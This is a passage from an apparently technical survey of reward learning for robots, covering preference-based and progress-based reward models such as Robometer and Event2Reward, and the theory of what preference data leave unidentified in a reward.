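A vision-language model may also answer that it has no preference. In Müller and Kudenko's tests, each model gave fewer "no preference" answers on tasks where its other answers were more accurate, so these answers are partly a sign that the comparison is hard. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces their number by asking only about pairs that are both informative and easy enough to tell apart. The agent starts with guidance that the model writes and later switches to a reward learned from preferences. It succeeded 88.9% of the time on average across manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points more than the methods it was compared with, and it learned three tasks on a real two-armed robot.

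Selecting pairs in this way conflicts with the older practice of asking about pairs on which several reward models disagree. Those pairs tend to be close calls, which are informative if the judge gets them right but harmful if it guesses.

Another way to save questions is to have the model rank several images at once. Katkuri and Kawada (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, train a reward model on such rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best image of all and then the best of those that remain. For three images with scores a, b and c, the probability of ranking them in that order is

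[eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)] × [eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶜ)].

Ranking five images gives the order of ten pairs with one question, and the results were competitive with pairwise comparison. But one misread image can affect several of those orderings, so a ranking provides less information than ten independent answers.

All these methods use a general-purpose model to compare images. Other researchers train vision-language models specifically to estimate progress.

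### Judges, options and distances

| | Who judges | What the judge compares | What supplies the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | Usually a program, in two tasks also people | Two subgoals, each with the state where the agent proposed it | Steps taken by the lower policy, with failures counted as the maximum |
| PIPER | A program that tests whether the agent reached the goal | Two sequences of states and subgoals | The lower policy's value function |
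| GoalLadder | A vision-language model | Two images of states the agent has visited | Difference between compressed images |

In MENTOR and PIPER, the distance measures how hard a subgoal is for the lower policy to reach, which the judge doesn't know. A judge can see that a distant doorway is on the way to the goal without knowing whether the robot can get there yet. If the distance is wrong, the agent practises on subgoals that are too hard or too easy, but the lower policy still learns from a correct test of whether it reached the subgoal.

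GoalLadder has no such test. Its judge chooses the target, and the agent's reward for approaching it depends on visual distance, so an error in either can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. GoalLadder is also the only one of the three methods whose comparisons have to establish what the task means. MENTOR's judges rank ways of reaching a goal that the system already has as coordinates, and PIPER's program needs the goal's coordinates to produce its labels.

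## Robometer and Event2Reward

GoalLadder measured closeness by how much two camera images resembled each other. A progress model instead uses videos of completed tasks to learn how to estimate how far along an attempt is. It takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Because the instruction is an input, the same model can also score tasks that never appeared in its training data.

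Robometer and Event2Reward, both from 2026, are progress models that also learn from comparisons. Robometer's comparisons are between whole attempts, while Event2Reward's are between moments of the same attempt. The two papers disagree about which kind of comparison helps a robot learn.

### Elapsed time as a distance

The cheapest progress labels come from the clock. If a demonstration completes the task after T steps, the frame at step t gets the label

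p = t/T = 1 − (T − t)/T.

Here T − t is the number of steps left, so progress is 1 minus the distance to the goal divided by the length of the demonstration. A network trained on these labels learns an average over demonstrations, much as in dynamical distance learning, and in both cases the average includes only attempts that reached the goal.

Dividing by the demonstration's length T puts a two-second grasp and a five-minute assembly on the same scale, but the result no longer measures steps. A state with 10 steps to go gets 0.5 in a 20-step demonstration and 0.9 in a 100-step one.

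The labels also rise at every frame, which is roughly right for a skilled demonstrator but wrong for a robot that is still learning. Suppose a robot normally needs 100 steps to put a cup on a shelf, but at step 60 the cup falls back onto the table and stays there. Labels based on elapsed time still rise from 0.6 to 1, although the robot is about as far from finishing as it was before it grasped the cup. Leaving such attempts out of the training data avoids these false labels, but then the labels never fall, so the model can fit them by relying on signs that time has passed, whether or not the cup is still in the gripper. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Event2Reward* that such a model can reward the action that dropped the cup.

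Value order correlation, a common test, can't detect this problem. It measures how closely a model's scores follow elapsed time in videos of successful attempts, so a model that only tracked time would get a perfect result. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, makes the same objection. It also describes designs that hide elapsed time from the model. GVL, for example, shuffles the frames before a general-purpose model estimates the progress in each.

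### Scoring whole episodes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives each episode a single score from 1 to 5 for how much of the task the robot had completed by the end, without using frame labels. In simulation, learned scores of this kind trained policies nearly as well as the true reward did, while learned yes-or-no success labels worked much worse. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks.

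Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failed examples from them. They either cut a video short or kept the whole video and changed its instruction, so the robot appeared to be doing the wrong task. Changing the instruction is the reverse of hindsight relabelling, because it turns successes into failures. RoboReward's training set contains 45,000 scored episodes, and the better of the two RoboReward models ranked first of 22 models on the researchers' own benchmark.

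### Robometer's three losses

Robometer, released in March 2026, keeps the frame labels and adds comparisons between whole attempts. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to judge how much progress a failed attempt had made at each moment, but easy to tell that it was worse than a successful one.

The network is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. For every frame of the first video, it outputs a progress estimate and a probability that the task is complete. After the second video, it outputs a single number z, which should be positive if the first video shows the better attempt. Training minimises

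L = L_prog + L_succ + L_pref.

The model predicts a probability distribution over ten values between 0 and 1, and the mean of this distribution is its progress estimate. L_prog is the cross-entropy loss between the distribution and the label t/T.

L_succ is a cross-entropy loss on the success probability. The target is 1 once the task is complete and 0 before that. The loss gives extra weight to frames where the task is complete because they are rare.

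L_pref is −log σ(z) if the first video shows the better attempt and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second does, where σ is the logistic function.

This last loss resembles the one that Christiano and colleagues used, but z is a separate output rather than the difference between two scores. Comparisons train z and affect the progress estimates only through the layers that the outputs share. Liang and colleagues also trained a model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it ranked attempts much less accurately. They suggest that a model compares two videos better when it can process them together.

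### Where the comparisons come from

The training program builds its comparisons in three ways:

1. **Better against worse.** It pairs two attempts at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure, and prefers the more successful one.
2. **Wrong instruction.** It pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the model the instruction for one of them. The matching video wins, and every frame of the other gets a progress label of 0.
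3. **Rewound video.** It takes part of a successful demonstration and plays some or all of it backwards. The forward version wins, and the progress labels fall while the video runs backwards.

Almost none of this data required a person to express a preference. The closest thing to human judgment is in the 12,379 trajectories from RoboArena, a project in which people evaluate robot policies and score how much of each task the robot completed. For most other comparisons, the recorded outcome or the way the video was edited determines the winner. All of the comparisons express goal preferences, since an attempt wins by getting further with the task. If one robot sets a cup down gently and another slams it down, both count as successes.

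The full dataset has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, although some show the same attempt from different angles. Only about 13% come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those come from simulators. Some recordings continue for an unpredictable time after the task is finished, which makes t/T unreliable. Liang and colleagues used these recordings only for comparisons, so the preference loss let them include data that a model trained only on progress would have had to discard.

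### What the comparisons added

To test each part, Liang and colleagues first trained the model on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested it on LIBERO-90, a group of tasks it had not seen. They then repeated the test with the full dataset and new recordings of real robots.

The table shows the rank correlation between the final progress scores and the true quality of the attempts. The correlation is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table also shows how much higher successful attempts scored than failed ones.

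| Training | LIBERO-90: rank correlation | LIBERO-90: gap in scores | Real robots: rank correlation | Real robots: gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.63 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.92 means 96%. The two RoboReward models reached 0.50 and 0.47 on the real-robot recordings. Value order correlation on LIBERO-90 was already 0.96 with progress only, so that metric would have given little reason to add anything.

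The increase from 0.74 to 0.92 probably overstates the benefit of failed attempts. Liang and colleagues made the LIBERO failures by adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations, so the model was trained and tested on the same kind of failure. On real robots, adding failures raised the correlation by only 0.10.

Rewound videos were the most useful of the three kinds of comparison. Removing them lowered the correlation on real robots from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing wrong instructions lowered it to 0.56 and removing better-against-worse pairs to 0.59. Rewinding requires no failed attempts, and it is the main source of falling progress labels.

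Liang and colleagues also trained policies on two LIBERO-90 tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policies learned faster with the full model than with either reduced version, and two to four times as efficiently as with a sparse reward.

### Robometer and RoboReward on a real robot

In the main real-robot experiment, an arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. A pretrained policy succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of reinforcement learning, success rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so these rates represent 17 and 11 successes.

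RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. The training program treated a top score as success, so it ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. During training, RoboReward's scores produced 45 false successes and 6 real ones, while Robometer's produced 18 real successes and no false ones. In a second task, the robot had to put a corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often counted corn that had landed beside the pot as a success. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer.

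These mistakes are surprising because RoboReward's training included videos with the wrong instruction. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues built it to score finished episodes, whereas this experiment used it to decide when to stop. Repeated checks give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each check had a 1% chance of falsely reporting success, 30 checks would produce at least one false success in 26% of episodes. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark of finished episodes, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.75 for a smaller Robometer model trained on the same data.

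In the bowl task, the robot received −1 + p at every step before success, where p is the predicted progress. If p is correct, the reward equals −(T − t)/T, which is minus the fraction of the distance remaining. Robometer therefore uses the same kind of reward as dynamical distance learning, on a different scale, and errors in p can change which policy is best.

### Comparing moments within an attempt

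The outcome of an attempt is a poor guide to what happened along the way. A failed attempt may have brought a cup most of the way to a shelf, and a successful one may include a drop and a second grasp. Event2Reward, from October 2026, therefore learns from comparisons within a single attempt. The robot has clearly made less progress just after dropping the cup than just before, even though nobody can say exactly how much less.

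The model receives the instruction, an image of the start, the five most recent images and, if available, an image of the goal. It outputs a progress score p. Successful attempts without any mishap provide labels based on elapsed time, as in Robometer. For other attempts, annotators mark events and a reference frame a, such as the last frame before the drop. The model's score for a later frame t must then fit the event:

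- If progress stalled, the loss is max(|p_t − p_a| − 0.02, 0)².
- If the attempt got no further than the reference frame, the loss is max(p_t − p_a, 0)².
- If the robot lost progress and never recovered it, the loss is max(p_t − p_a + 0.1, 0)².
- If the robot lost progress and later recovered it at frame r, the loss for frames in between is max(p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + m, 0)². The margin m is 0.1, or half the lower reference score if that is smaller.

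Suppose the cup falls and stays on the table, and the model gives a score of 0.60 just before the drop and 0.65 after it. The loss is (0.65 − 0.60 + 0.1)² = 0.0225. The loss is zero once the later score is 0.50 or below. The annotation determines the direction of the change, and the 0.1 margin sets its minimum size. During each update, the algorithm treats the score before the drop as a fixed reference, so the model can't reduce the loss by raising it.

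For reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues use progress as a shaping potential, which preserves the optimal policy of the underlying reward:

reward = task reward + γp_{t+1} − p_t.

With γ close to 1, a correct fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives the robot a reward of about −0.3, while a mistaken rise from 0.6 to 0.65 gives it about +0.05. In the real-robot experiments, the task reward came from a person's judgment of whether each episode had succeeded, whereas Robometer detected success automatically.

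### Marking events

Event2Reward's comparisons depend on people watching the videos, unlike most of Robometer's. Nie and colleagues started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, of which about 65% were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, first searched each recording for events, then examined the frames around them more closely. Human annotators marked every retained recording without seeing the model's answers, and other reviewers resolved disagreements.

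Annotators followed rules based on the state of the task rather than the robot's movement. Missing an object, for example, counts as lost progress only if the robot had already been holding it. On 8,146 recordings from RoboArena, the model and the annotators chose the same main category 87.6% of the time. Reviewers looked at 1,370 disputed or incomplete cases and supported the human annotation in 79%. Of 800 cases checked where the model and annotators had agreed, 26 needed correction.

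Adapting the reward model to a new task takes much less work. For each real-robot task, a person needed about one minute to mark the events in five imperfect attempts.

### The controlled test

Nie and colleagues then tested whether a robot learns more from comparisons within attempts than from comparisons between attempts. They used the same 4-billion-parameter vision-language model as Robometer and first trained it on elapsed time. From that starting point, they trained several versions with different signals. The versions trained on preferences and on event comparisons used the same 2,559 additional attempts.

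Each version then supplied the shaping reward for training policies on four simulated tasks from LIBERO-10, with five runs per task. The first results column is the normalised area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over training. "Drops recognised" is the share of frames after an unrecovered loss that the model scored below the reference frame. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores within an attempt, averaged over attempts.

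| Reward signal | Learning-curve area | Success at last evaluation | Drops recognised | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% | – | – |
| Robometer as released | 20.8% | 49.6% | – | – |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Elapsed time and trajectory preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Elapsed time and event comparisons | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |
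| Event comparisons alone | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 0.002 |

Adding trajectory preferences barely changed the area, while adding event comparisons nearly doubled it. A control model trained on the same mixture of videos without the event loss had an area of 19.1%, so the improvement came from the comparisons and not from the choice of videos.

The result has two weaknesses. Nie and colleagues trained only one reward model for each row, so the five runs show how much policy learning varies but not how much the reward models do. It is also unclear why the event comparisons helped so much. The best version for policy learning recognised only 54.5% of the drops, compared with 41.6% for elapsed time alone and about 50% for random scores. It still gave too high a score to nearly half the frames after a drop.

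### How event comparisons lose their scale

The model trained further on event comparisons alone recognised the most drops but produced the worst policies because its scores were almost all the same. The comparisons trained it to put scores in the right order, but did not determine how far apart they should be. Its scores varied by only 0.0021 within an attempt, on average, so the shaping reward was tiny compared with the reward of 1 for success.

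The losses also make such a collapse likely. Because the reference score is fixed during each update, three of the four losses can only push scores down. The stall loss can push a score up, but only if that score is more than 0.02 below the reference. If all scores are close to zero, the losses for stalls, attempts that got no further and recovered drops almost vanish, while the loss for unrecovered drops is about 0.1² = 0.01 per frame. Labels based on elapsed time prevent the collapse because they require scores close to 1 at the end of every successful demonstration.

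Multiplying the collapsed scores by about 240 would give them roughly the same range as the combined model's scores, but would also magnify any noise in them. Nie and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment shows only that event comparisons alone fail at a fixed shaping strength. The order learned from those comparisons may still be useful.

### Event2Reward on more tasks

The complete system uses a newer vision-language model and about 20,000 hours of pretraining video. Across 40 LIBERO tasks, policies trained with it succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, compared with 44.4% for the sparse reward and 48.0% for a version of Robometer adapted to the same tasks. Robometer did worse than the sparse reward in two of the four groups of tasks.

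On real robots, Nie and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes of training and repeated every experiment three times. On three precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable, Event2Reward averaged 60.0% and Robometer 37.8%. On three easier manipulation tasks, Event2Reward averaged 90.0% and Robometer 81.7%.

Training on the large annotated dataset added little in one group of ten LIBERO tasks. A version that skipped this stage succeeded 70.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the full system, and the difference in learning-curve area was small enough to be due to chance. Both versions had learned from annotated attempts at the test tasks, so a few relevant examples may provide most of the benefit.

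### Why the papers disagree about preferences

Trajectory preferences clearly improved the ranking of attempts in Robometer's ablation but did not improve policy learning in Event2Reward's controlled test. Both tests used the same vision-language model, so the choice of model can't account for the difference.

Nie and colleagues' version did learn to compare attempts. They tested it on 433 pairs of new attempts, each consisting of a success and a failure at the same task. The preference output picked the successful attempt 95.0% of the time on average across ten tasks, and 98.3% on the four tasks used for policy learning. But the robot's reward came from the progress output, and a model can identify which of two videos ended better without giving useful progress scores at each step.

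The comparisons also differed, because Nie and colleagues used only pairs of a success and a failure at the same task. The first improvement in Robometer's ablation, from 0.63 to 0.74, came before the training data contained any failures, so it must have come from rewound videos and wrong instructions, neither of which the controlled test included. Rewinding also teaches the model that progress can fall within an attempt, which makes it an artificial version of Event2Reward's comparisons. Both papers are therefore consistent with the idea that a progress model needs examples of falling progress. Rewinding can't supply all of these examples, because a reversed video can show a robot taking a cup back off the shelf but not a cup slipping out of its gripper.

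How progress is converted into reward may matter just as much. Suppose a model scores every step of a failed attempt 0.2 too high. If the robot receives −1 + p at each step, as in Robometer's bowl task, the error adds 48 to the undiscounted return of a 240-step episode. If progress is instead used for shaping, as a potential that ends at zero, the errors cancel except for −0.2 from the first state. Comparisons between attempts help correct the overall level of the scores, which strongly affects Robometer's reward but has little effect on shaping. Shaping depends on changes from one moment to the next, which Event2Reward's comparisons address directly. Nie and colleagues used shaping for every learned reward, including Robometer's.

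The data also differed in amount and kind. The controlled test used fewer than 5,000 simulated attempts, all by a learned policy, so it can't show what preferences add when a model trains on a million varied trajectories. Robometer's evidence on policy learning is also limited, since its ablation covered only two tasks and the best version included both preferences and failed attempts.

Robometer and Event2Reward also each found their own method best in their own tests. A fairer experiment would train several reward models of each kind, include all three of Robometer's comparisons, and use every model both as a direct reward and as a potential. Good evidence so far supports using preferences between attempts to rank or filter whole attempts. For shaping, the evidence is stronger for comparisons within attempts, but it comes mainly from one test on four tasks.

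### Other progress models and independent tests

Other researchers have changed the labels. According to Nie and colleagues, RynnValue (August 2026) predicts the actual time left until the task is complete, which avoids dividing by the length of the demonstration. World Value Models (June 2026) builds on a video model and creates flat or falling progress labels by repeating or reversing frames.

*Grana* (2026) assigns numeric labels even to failed attempts. In one example, a robot has completed six of nine subtasks and fails 8.33 seconds into inserting a screw. The fastest attempt took 9 seconds to reach 0.95 on this subtask, so the label just before the failure is 0.95 × 8.33/9, or about 0.88. The label then resets, and if it resets to zero, progress on the whole task falls from 0.76 to 0.67. Event2Reward would require only that the score fall by some minimum amount. *The Right Kind of Wrong*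 (2026), which fine-tunes Robometer, is more cautious and labels only the last frame of a failed attempt.

Robometer also judges success less reliably on some new data. On a set of simulated tasks in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), the released model had a balanced accuracy of 71%, where guessing would give 50%.

Two recent benchmarks from other groups found the same weakness that Event2Reward tries to fix. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tested models on 35 tasks for robots with two arms. In some videos the robot corrects a mistake, and in others it tries and fails, or carries on regardless. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when progress was lost, and even strong models had trouble recognising a successful recovery.

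Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models, including Robometer and RynnValue, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among them, but scores during an attempt tracked the attempt's course more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. None of the models indicated when the camera did not show the part of the scene needed to judge success.

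## What comparisons and distances leave undetermined

More data would correct only some of the errors in these reward models. Two different rewards can predict exactly the same answers, and then no number of answers can show which one the person had in mind. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

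Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of data. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. If the aim is to find an optimal policy, the ambiguity is harmless as long as all the candidate reward functions have the same optimal policies. Doubling every reward and potential-based shaping are both harmless in this sense, but reversing the sign of every reward is not. Skalse and colleagues add that learning algorithms often stop short of the optimal policy, so how the candidates rank suboptimal policies may also matter.

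### What unlimited comparisons determine

Their results on comparisons assume that people judge a segment by its partial return and that the learner is given the discount factor. In the table, "noiseless" means that the person always picks the segment with the higher return. A transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if the agent can't get to it from any starting state.

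| Comparisons | What unlimited data leave open | Same optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, segments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry, complete trajectories | Rewards of unreachable transitions; shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes, in all reachable states |
| Noiseless, segments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions; the overall scale; in some environments, much more | Not always |
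| Noiseless, complete trajectories | At least the scale, the same kind of shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions | Not always |

If a person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the segments can be any length, a learner with unlimited data can work out each reward directly. It knows how often the person prefers one segment to another, and the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in return. For example, if the person prefers a certain step to an empty segment 27% of the time, the reward for that step is log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. But this requires comparing segments of different lengths, including empty ones, and annotators normally see clips of equal length.

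Comparisons of complete trajectories determine slightly less about the reward. Shaping changes the return of a complete trajectory by −Φ(s₀). If every starting state has the same potential, all returns change by the same amount and every comparison stays the same.

A person who makes mistakes at the Bradley-Terry rate provides more information than one who never makes them, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are, as well as which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this benefit depends on the precise form of the noise, and real mistakes are unlikely to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

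### Where partial return fails

Knox and colleagues, who proposed that people judge by regret, also proved in 2022 that partial return can fail to identify the reward in three situations. They also treat a difference between rewards as harmless only if the optimal policies are the same, but they compare only segments of equal length.

Comparisons based on partial return can fail to determine the best action when the answers are noiseless. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the answers are identical. One remedy is to ask the person, before the outcome is known, whether they would take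 the gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between such lotteries leave only harmless ambiguity.

The same failure can occur without any randomness. Suppose the agent can leave a building by a one-step exit with a penalty of 10, or by a two-step detour with a penalty of 4 per step. The detour is better because its total penalty is 8. If each of its steps had a penalty of 6, the total would be 12 and the exit would be better. But anyone who compares single steps ranks the exit as the worst step in both cases.

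Comparisons of single-step segments also do not determine the discount factor. If the agent can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later, the later reward is worth 1.94 now with γ = 0.99 but only 0.25 with γ = 0.5. Someone who compares just the two rewarded steps prefers the larger reward whichever discount factor applies. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of reward learning for language models rely on segments of length one.

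The remaining failure, which they say arose dramatically in their own experiments, concerns tasks that can end after different numbers of steps. It matters most for agents with goals.

### A constant that keeps the agent from its goal

Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes it to +1, so the return of an n-step segment changes from −n to +n. Any two segments of equal length gain the same 2n, so the difference between their returns doesn't change, and neither does any Bradley-Terry probability. Therefore, no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can distinguish the two rewards.

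The two rewards have opposite optimal policies. Under the original reward, an agent four steps from the goal gets −4 for going straight there and −50 for wandering for a full episode of 50 steps. Under the new reward, it gets 4 for going straight there and 50 for staying away, so it will avoid the goal even if the comparisons it used to learn what the goal looks like are accurate.

Noise in the answers doesn't help determine the constant, since the constant doesn't change the probabilities of the answers. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lists this free constant among the difficulties its proof has to work around.

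The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, because adding 2 to every step is then the same as shaping with a constant potential of −2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this potential is −200, and each step receives 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2. When a task can end, however, the potential must be zero at the end, so shaping would add 200 at the final step. The constant adds only 2, and the missing 198 makes finishing unattractive.

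One practical remedy is to give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Then, if the agent receives −1 per step before reaching the goal and 0 per step afterwards, adding 2 to every reward changes these to +1 and +2, and the agent still does best to reach the goal early.

The other is to include segments that end early and to fix the reward after the end at zero. For example, a three-step segment that reaches the goal after one step has a true return of −1, and one that never reaches it has a true return of −3, so the person prefers the first. The shifted reward gives returns of 1 and 3, which predicts the opposite preference. This is why Knox and colleagues had to add such pairs in the van experiment before partial return worked.

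### What regret can identify

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies. This holds with or without noise in the answers, and even if the learner doesn't know the discount factor.

Only optimal segments have a regret of zero, so they tie for first in the ranking, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. The added constant is no longer a problem, because if each step really earned +1, walking to the goal would be a mistake and the person would give different answers.

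The theorem assumes that every possible pair of segments of the chosen length appears infinitely often. It also assumes that the person chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses either segment equally often when their regret is equal. The learner must use the same model of preferences and be able to consider any reward function and discount factor.

The theorem also requires people to recognise an optimal action in any state, so it is most useful for skills they understand well, such as driving a van around a small map.

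### Carrying the reward to new dynamics

People often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, for example when they train a robot in simulation. Comparisons by partial return don't determine the rewards of impossible transitions, which is harmless only while those transitions remain impossible. In the corridor with the one-way door, the agent can't step from cell 3 back to cell 2. If someone props the door open, the learned reward for that step is whatever the network extrapolated. Shaping doesn't cause this problem, because the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds for any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same.

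Data that depend only on Q-values leave even more of the reward undetermined. They include preferences based on regret in random environments, where regret doesn't depend on good or bad luck. A Q-value includes only the average reward over an action's outcomes, so the rewards of individual outcomes can change as long as their average doesn't.

Suppose a robot throws a toy at a shelf, and it lands there half the time and on the floor otherwise. The true rewards are 1 for the shelf and −1 for the floor, which average 0. Rewards of −9 for the shelf and 9 for the floor also average 0 and fit the data just as well. If a better arm then raises the success rate to 90%, the true average becomes 0.8 and the other becomes −7.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose transition probabilities have changed and any average you choose, some reward fits all the old data and gives that action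 that average in the new environment.

This proof requires a reward that can depend on the next state. That is a natural choice for goals, since success depends on whether the toy ends up on the shelf.

### Comparing states under a fixed goal

In HuGE, people compare two states with the same goal g in mind, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the scores f(s, g) and f(s′, g). Now add any number b(g) to all the scores for goal g. The difference becomes

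[f(s, g) + b(g)] − [f(s′, g) + b(g)] = f(s, g) − f(s′, g),

so the probability is the same. The offset can be different for every goal, because no question ever involves two goals at once. If a state has a score of −2 for "cup on the shelf" and −6 for "drawer open", nobody can conclude that it is closer to the first goal than to the second.

The offset b(g) does not affect HuGE, because the factor exp(αb(g)) cancels in its sampling formula. The offset is also harmless if the score is used as a potential that is set to zero when the episode ends.

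Using the score directly as the reward, though, can bring back the problem of the added constant, with a different constant for each goal. Suppose the score equals −d + 3 for the shelf and −d − 3 for the drawer, where d is the true distance, and reaching a goal ends the episode. The robot can collect a reward of 2 per step indefinitely by hovering one step short of the shelf, so it would fail at that task. Hovering one step short of the drawer gives a reward of −4 per step, so the robot would reach the drawer to end the episode.

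Noiseless answers determine even less, because they depend only on the order of the states for each goal. Any change to the scores that preserves this order fits the answers equally well. The order is enough for an agent that always moves to the best-ranked neighbouring state, but not for one that adds up scores along a route.

Correctly comparing every pair of states may not determine which route is better. Suppose two routes have three states each, with penalties of (5, 1, 1) on the first and (3, 3, 2) on the second. The totals are 7 and 8, so the first route is better. Squaring every penalty keeps the states in the same order, but the totals become 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 and 9 + 9 + 4 = 22, which makes the second route better.

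In theory, Bradley-Terry noise solves this by determining the gaps between scores. But those gaps reflect how consistently people answer, not the number of steps between states. If people compare states near the goal carefully and distant ones carelessly, the scores will spread out near the goal and bunch together far from it, which distorts the totals much as squaring does.

### What a distance can settle

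A temporal distance is measured in steps and is zero at the goal. Comparison scores have no fixed unit or zero. When the goal g is a single known state, subtracting f(g, g) from every score for that goal sets the zero. To supply the unit, one can fit an increasing curve that converts each score into a number of steps. If the scores and distances rank the states differently, no such curve exists, and either the scores or the distances are wrong or the person cares about something other than the number of steps.

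The distance to a goal doesn't indicate whether the person wants it. An agent can learn every distance in a room, including how far it is from a tidy table and from a broken vase, and still have no basis for preferring one to the other.

Distances also don't determine how to trade one goal against another. Suppose a plate is 4 steps away and a cup is 10. If the person thinks the plate is worth 5 steps of effort and the cup 20, the robot should fetch the cup, for a net benefit of 10 rather than 1. A robot that knew only the distances might fetch the plate. People could provide the missing information by comparing the two goals directly, for example by saying whether they would rather have the plate after 4 steps or the cup after 10. If every step takes the same effort, someone who chooses the cup values it at least 6 steps more than the plate. Repeating the question with different step counts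 would narrow the range of possible differences.

Preferences about the route, such as staying away from the vase, also remain undetermined unless people compare routes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to rewards with several objectives. It first identifies which rewards would produce the same answers, then examines what one can still guarantee.

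Watching people act would not necessarily fill these gaps. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to shaping, under a standard model in which people choose better actions more often. This ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment, but the model assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who don't discount future rewards exponentially. In their example, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full amount. A gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising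 is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they may go home instead. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such people generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most of these results assume that the learner interprets people's answers correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right. A particularly common error is to treat a judgement about how promising something is as a judgement about reward.

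The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so it is the negative of regret. For an agent that receives −1 per step in a deterministic environment, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, standing still has −1, and a step directly away has −2.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner approximates the advantage and uses it as the reward. If the approximation is exact, it is a shaped version of the true reward, so the mistake is harmless and can help. In 100 small simulated environments, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. Reinforcement learning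 is unnecessary if the learned function is treated as an advantage, because the agent can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

In practice, the learned scores are off by some amount that comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine. For the agent that receives −1 per step, the scores can safely be too high by any amount less than 1. A loop of L steps returns the agent to its starting point, so the advantages along it add up to −L. If every score is too high by c, the total becomes (c − 1)L. This is negative when c is below 1, so the agent avoids loops and takes the shortest route to the goal, but if c is above 1, it gains from every loop and never reaches the goal.

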